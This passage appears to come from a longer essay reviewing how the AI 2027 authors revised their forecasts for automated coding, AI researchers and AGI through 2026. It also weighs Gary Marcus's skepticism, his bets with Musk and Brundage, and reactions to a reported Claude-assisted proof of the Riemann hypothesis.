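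| Date of forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
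| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

(By AGI the authors mean AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. They now call this "top-expert-dominating AI".)

The April change came partly from measurements and partly from judgement. New models had kept to the fast trend in METR's time horizons, so Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their estimates of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. Kokotajlo also judged that full automation of coding would need a horizon of one year at 80% success, rather than three, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

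By August the team wanted a method that didn't depend on guessing the required horizon. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore used coding uplift, or how much faster AI makes a company's software engineers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that engineers were working at twice their unaided speed, that the uplift minus 1 doubled every five months, and that an Automated Coder corresponded to a twentyfold uplift. On these estimates, the uplift minus 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028.

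The required uplift is easier to guess than the required horizon, but the starting uplift is still very uncertain. Kokotajlo took a rough lower bound of 1.04 from a METR study, while Anthropic's staff had estimated about 4. With everything else held fixed, the Automated Coder arrives in spring 2030 if uplift starts at 1.04 and in autumn 2027 if it starts at 4. The full forecasts also varied widely. Kokotajlo's 80% range ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070. Brendan Halstead, the third author, had a median of January 2029.

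Then METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had made overall progress 1.7 times as fast, which put events five months ahead of the scenario. They all now expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed down. At that milestone, a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. They put the chance of top-expert-dominating AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

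In the August forecast, even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three, gave less than a 4% chance to so large a speed-up by November. So the model was badly wrong within three months, this time by predicting progress that was too slow, and the forecasters couldn't say with any confidence why. Several of the simpler methods they used as a cross-check gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028, but much of the underlying data came from one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the change was in the right direction but still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objected that the tasks AI manages inside OpenAI and Google are over a hundred times shorter than AI 2027's curve predicts.

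The November 2026 median forecast doesn't vindicate AI 2027 any more than the November 2025 median refuted it. Both are changes of opinion by the same people, though Marcus treated the earlier one as official.

### From faster research to superintelligence

The best objection to the November forecast concerns the step from an automated AI researcher to an AI that is superhuman at everything. Karthik Tadepalli had second thoughts after writing an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR measured how fast AI was helping to build better AI, not whether an AI that is superhuman at AI research soon becomes superhuman at everything else. People with long timelines usually dispute that step because they expect progress to stall on things AI research can't supply, such as data from other fields. METR's report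 gives them no reason to change their minds.

Marcus had much the same doubt about training data. Tadepalli finds such a bottleneck plausible but says he hasn't thought about it enough to argue for it. His point is therefore about what the evidence covers, and he is right about that.

He also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the compute used for training, but not in the compute used for experiments. Tadepalli calculated that if experimental compute had grown at twice its trend, that alone would make progress 1.24 times as fast. A company whose researchers have suddenly become more productive has every reason to give them more chips. He also found the staff's own estimates hard to believe. A sevenfold speed-up in each researcher's work would imply that Anthropic would sooner fire 98% of its researchers than give up frontier AI. When OpenAI asked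 its researchers a question of this sort, the median answer was that they would trade 40% of their headcount, which Tadepalli converts to a speed-up of about 1.3. (OpenAI's question compared frontier AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, so the full effect of AI should be larger.)

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, partly answers the question. He thinks METR's findings strongly support the claim that AI will soon automate AI research, and moderately support the separate claim that progress will then keep accelerating to superintelligence. Better models supplied much more research labour than he had expected, and the extra labour seems to have sped up progress without faster growth in training compute. This counts against the view that labour barely helps unless compute grows with it. But he thinks a shortage of compute could still cap the speed-up later, and that it "could still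 go either way". He also grants that the inference weakens if experimental compute grew unusually fast, as Tadepalli suspects it did. Because the feedback loop he describes is confined to AI research, his argument adds little to what Tadepalli says about other fields.

Marcus has continued to predict against AGI. At a summit in Dubai in December 2026, he said his "number one" prediction was no AGI in 2027, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *NYU profesöründen "2027'de yapay genel zekaya ulaşılamayacak" öngörüsü*. The report of his talk mentions neither METR's findings nor the authors' new forecast. The two sides disagree less about this than they seem to. If the authors give top-expert-dominating AI a 35% to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, they give the same range to its not arriving, so Marcus's prediction could come true without surprising them. They disagree more about whether a Superhuman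 AI Researcher will arrive in 2027, though Marcus could accept even that and still deny, as Tadepalli does, that AGI must follow.

### If the companies slow down

Lifland and colleagues' recent forecasts are conditional. In August they said they were forecasting a world in which companies go as fast as is technically feasible, and their November forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. The same post urges the whole industry to pause or slow down. If companies take that advice and 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, the forecast would be neither right nor wrong, because its condition was not met.

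Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #197* that Anthropic has taken steps of its own, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described in the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier: Part 2*. The forecast assumes no substantial slowdown, and steps by one company may not amount to one, so people could later disagree about whether that condition held.

That argument would fail if the whole industry paused for a year, and a miss would then be very weak evidence against short timelines. In the invented example, suppose a pause raises the chance of a miss under short timelines from 0.6 to 0.9. A miss then lowers the reader's credence in short timelines only from 40% to about 39%. Governments and companies are also most likely to pause if AI looks dangerously capable, so a pause would tend to come in cases where AI 2027's forecast had been on course.

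## How Marcus's record of skepticism shapes his reading

Marcus's doubts about AI 2027 come from a technical argument he first made in the 1990s and from watching AI's promoters miss their own dates since then. He has also made dated predictions and bets, so his record can be checked in the same way.

### Generalising beyond the training data

*The algebraic mind* (Marcus, 2001) is a book about whether a brain made of neurons can follow abstract rules. In one example, people are shown that 1010 gives 1010, 0100 gives 0100 and 1110 gives 1110. When asked what 1111 gives, they answer 1111. In the chapter *Relations between Variables*, Marcus reported that a small neural network with the same kind of training generally returns 1110.

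The cause is back-propagation, the usual method of training neural networks. Each digit has its own input unit, and each training step changes a connection from that unit by roughly

learning rate × error × activity of the input unit.

The last digit is 0 in every example, so its input unit is never active and its connections never change. The output unit for that digit learns only to give 0. Nothing in the training shows that all four digits follow one rule. Marcus called the region around the examples the "training space", and argued that such networks can fill in gaps inside it but can't carry a rule outside it. People can apply rules to new cases. He and his colleagues had found that seven-month-old babies picked up patterns such as ABA or ABB from two minutes of made-up syllables, and recognised them in syllables they had never heard.

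The claim covered only networks that spread each variable over several units and learn by back-propagation or similar methods. Marcus said that other networks could learn the copying rule, and he thought the brain might use neurons to manipulate symbols.

*Deep Learning* (Marcus, 2018) extended the argument to the much larger networks of the day. It listed ten weaknesses, including their need for large amounts of data and how easily people could fool them, and traced many of these weaknesses to the same failure outside the training space. For example, an AI that had mastered the video game Breakout failed when researchers moved the paddle to a slightly different height. Marcus wanted to keep deep learning as one tool among several and combine it with symbolic methods, such as logic and ordinary computer programs.

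In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus turned to scaling, the practice of improving language models with more data and computing power. He wrote that the "scaling laws" were only observations and that returns might already be diminishing. He also described a 2021 contest in NetHack, a dungeon game with a new map every time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

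Some of Marcus's skepticism has aged well. In February 2025, Marcus (2025) wrote in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI, and by then companies were also relying on other methods, such as training on problems with checkable answers. But progress did not hit a wall, and METR's time horizons kept growing, at a faster rate than before. In 2018 Marcus had also written that deep learning had little to offer on common-sense questions such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, a question today's chatbots answer easily.

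It is harder to say whether Marcus was right about symbols. In 2022 he counted AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, as a hybrid because it combined neural networks with symbolic search. By that standard, every coding agent is also a hybrid, because it uses a language model to write and run programs. In *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* (Marcus, 2025), he noted that hybrid AI was "starting to rise". If the companies have adopted the hybrid approach he recommended, his old case against deep learning alone is no longer a reason to expect AGI to be late. But in a 2025 interview with Communications of the ACM, he said that even a hybrid wouldn't be enough to build a system that observes something and forms a structured picture of how it works.

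### Broken promises

Marcus also bases his expectation of delay on how often similar forecasts have come true. In May 2025 he called it "inexcusable" for a team of forecasters to ignore AI's history of broken promises. He cited hallucinations, driverless cars (which by his count had reached about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities) and Google Duplex, a system for handling everyday business by telephone that Google showed off in 2018. Marcus and Davis doubted Duplex at the time, and seven years later it still hadn't fully materialised. Marcus has long cited a 2016 forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, who said people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. In 2022 Marcus wrote that AI had not replaced a single radiologist.

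He applies the same rule to Elon Musk. In April 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one human around the end of 2025. In August 2026, he said that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus treated this as the old prediction with a new date, and complained that reporters repeat such forecasts without checking the forecaster's record.

Independent evidence supports expecting delay. *2025 in AI predictions*, an annual review, found that most of the forecasts it checked for 2025 overestimated AI. It also noted that people who make public predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect a lot from it. Marcus's own examples are famous failures, and several began as sales pitches. Ordinary forecasts can be more accurate. When Epoch AI checked a survey's predictions for five benchmarks related to AI research, the median forecast was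 mostly accurate.

The base rate also says little about how long the delay will be. Take the promise of 2012 that everyone would have driverless cars by 2017. Thirteen years later it had come true in only a few cities, so a five-year forecast had taken at least 2.6 times as long as promised. Stretching AI 2027's 33 months to superintelligence by the same factor gives

33 × 2.6 ≈ 86 months,

or mid-2032. The factor is a minimum, since most cities still had no such cars, so decades remain possible. But one could accept Marcus's favourite example in full and still expect superintelligence in the early 2030s.

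### The offers to Musk and the predictions for 2025

In 2022 Elon Musk said that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 that it wouldn't. The entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa matched the sum and others raised the pool to $500,000, as Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) recounted in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*. To count as AGI, an AI would have to manage three of five tasks: follow a film, understand a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write a large bug-free program, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk did not reply. In April 2024 Marcus offered him a $1 million bet, which an investor raised to $10 million, Marcus wrote in *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Marcus says Musk ignored that offer and another $1 million one in 2026.

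At the end of 2024 Marcus published 25 predictions for 2025 in *Review of past predictions*, sorted by how confident he was. A year later he judged that 16 of the 17 "high confidence" ones had come true. Many of these were easy to get right because they said that something would continue, such as copyright lawsuits, hallucinations and rising power consumption. Predictions that the status quo will last another year are usually correct, but they are little help in predicting when it will end.

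Marcus made a more useful prediction that companies would endlessly hype agents that were far from reliable, except perhaps in very narrow uses. Newport reached much the same verdict in *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* He described ChatGPT Agent spending 14 minutes failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu, and found no equivalent of coding agents for other kinds of work. But AI 2027 depends on coding, which was the exception.

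Marcus's financial predictions were less accurate. With medium confidence, he predicted that 2025 "could well be" the year when the big AI companies' valuations started to fall. OpenAI's rose from just over $150 billion to $500 billion. He had already admitted to being "flat out wrong about investors" in 2024.

### The bet with Miles Brundage

On 30 December 2024 Marcus found someone who would bet. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wagered that AI would be able to do at least 8 of 10 tasks by the end of 2027. If he is right, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. If he is wrong, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (Marcus and Brundage, 2024) lists the tasks:

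1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and summarise it without spoilers or inventions.
2. Read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text.
3. Write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality, without obvious hallucinations.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
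6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description or by talking with a non-expert.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books, both fiction and non-fiction, with little or no human involvement.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make paradigm-shifting, Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check.

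A panel that both men accept will decide. Each task has to be feasible at modest cost, say $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. The AI can be tailored somewhat to each task, but it can't be ten separate systems.

At these stakes, Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning, p, is about 91%, the solution to 2,000p = 20,000(1 − p). The stakes overstate his risk, because both men promised to donate their sums whoever wins, so the bet only decides who picks the charities. In January 2025, forecasters gave him a 17% chance in Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*, far below the break-even chance. On a related question, Metaculus forecasters gave a 96% chance that AI would manage more than two of Marcus's "proposed AI achievements" before 2030, which is close to the condition for AGI that Marcus had offered Musk in 2022.

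The new terms are much harder to meet. Brundage wins only if AI completes at least eight of the ten tasks, and three of them require work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel. He could lose even if AI automated coding and most of AI research. A win for Marcus would therefore count against AI 2027's forecast of superintelligence in December 2027, since a superintelligence should pass all ten tasks, but it would be much weaker evidence about the earlier milestones.

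In September 2026 Marcus wrote that the number of tasks AI had solved "still looks to be approximately zero". On coding, the wording favours him. Claude has handled programs far longer than 10,000 lines, as in its translation of Bun, but there an expert supervised it and the old program served as the specification. The task asks for bug-free code, reliably, for a non-expert, and in May 2026 Claude still failed about a quarter of Anthropic's hardest coding assignments. (Few human programmers would meet the standard either.)

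His count is more doubtful for reading and mathematics. *2025 in AI predictions* agreed with Marcus that no AI had managed more than four tasks by the end of 2025, but said that AI could "perhaps" pass the reading task. For the proofs, Marcus and Brundage later adopted an easier test, which requires a perfect score on 20 papers from different areas of mathematics that rely only on results in formal libraries or a short step away from them. Two months after Marcus's count, Claude helped to produce a computer-checked proof far longer than any of those papers. One proof of a new result, made with an expert's help, doesn't meet that test, but it is hard to believe after this that the tenth task is still far off.

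The same review collected Brundage's own forecast from 2025, which was "very roughly, something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects by end of 2027". He had also expected AI to become capable in 2025 of causing a very serious incident, with billions in damage or hundreds of deaths, a prediction the review rated "likely false".

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had gone unproved for more than 150 years. The Associated Press covered the announcement in *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026). The communities around Lean, a program that checks proofs, and its library Mathlib then verified the proof, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann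 Hypothesis*. In August, Howlett had said in *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* that Claude couldn't do it. According to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI whom Mowshowitz quotes, forecasters had expected a proof in 2035 until a week before the announcement, which makes the proof a large exception to the rule that AI runs late.

In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but explained why he didn't think it meant much for AGI. Claude had not done it alone, since Alpöge had guided it for months. The proof filled 250,000 pages and, as far as Marcus had heard, introduced no new techniques. It also relied on Lean and on Mathlib's two million lines of formal mathematics, and he thought biology, business and robotics had no comparable resource. The proof reminded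 him of the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which used special-purpose brute force that was of little use for anything else.

Marcus may have understated Claude's share of the work. Zilber (2026), in *Anthropic researcher claims Claude cracked legendary $1M math problem*, reported that Alpöge said Claude made critical breakthroughs beyond Alpöge's own expertise. That account is compatible with months of human guidance, but it describes more than brute force under a mathematician's direction.

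Marcus can fairly call his reading consistent. At the end of 2024 he suggested, with low confidence, that models might become quite good wherever companies could make high-quality synthetic data and improve only incrementally elsewhere. He made the same point about mathematics and coding in his essay on AI 2027. Lean is also a symbolic program, and in 2022 he had listed formal verification among the advantages of symbols. A neural network working with a symbolic checker is close to what he had been recommending for years.

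The case that Marcus is protecting his view from contrary evidence starts with his own bets. In 2022 and again in 2024, he put the translation of proofs on a short list of tasks meant to show *general* intelligence. If success in mathematics counts for little because a computer can check the answers, that task should not have been on the list. He also hasn't said what result in mathematics or coding would surprise him, so his theory is compatible with any success in those fields. The comparison with Deep Blue is also weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude also writes most of Anthropic's code.

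On balance, Marcus has been consistent about where AI would succeed, but he badly underrates what that implies. Yudkowsky concluded from the same proof that the methods should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including building better AI. One proof can't establish that much, since research taste is still hard to test. But much of AI research can be checked, so Marcus's own rule about verifiable domains gives him less reason to doubt the scenario than he thinks.

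### Why the date matters to him

Marcus takes the risks of AI seriously. In his essay on AI 2027, he complained that the United States had passed almost no legislation on them, except on deepfake pornography. Since 2017 he has argued for a "CERN for AI", an international research effort modelled on the European physics laboratory, and he now wants it to work on safety and on more transparent kinds of AI. He warned that the world wasn't prepared for AGI and still wouldn't be in ten years unless people started to act.

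His political objection is that stories of imminent AGI speed up the race they are meant to slow. He called them "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, because the companies raise huge sums by persuading investors that AGI is close. He also objected that a plot built on conflict between America and China encourages hawks in both countries to give the companies more money and power, and to spend less on safety. He went further in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), arguing that a decade of warnings about extinction had made the leading companies richer and more powerful.

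This is plausible, but Marcus doesn't trace any particular investment or policy to such a warning, and by 2025 investors could also look at fast-growing revenue. A forecast also doesn't become less likely because it helps someone raise money. The argument does explain why, in November 2025, he put so much emphasis on Kokotajlo's later dates, since there is less reason to race for AGI if it isn't close.

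*AI 2027* comes from people who also want to slow the race. They published a detailed story partly to provoke people like Marcus. Lunt, in *My AI Predictions for 2027*, quotes Alexander as hoping that readers would say "no, that's totally wrong, and write their own thing". Lunt did, predicting that AI would not substantially speed up software projects by the end of 2027.

If superhuman AI could arrive in 2027, anyone who waits for certainty will warn of it too late, and Marcus concedes that he can't rule out AGI within ten years. On this point, he disagrees with the authors mostly about how governments react to a frightening date. Krishnan, the White House adviser, was angry when the forecasts moved later. That gives Marcus some support, since an official who feels misled by one date is less likely to listen to the next.
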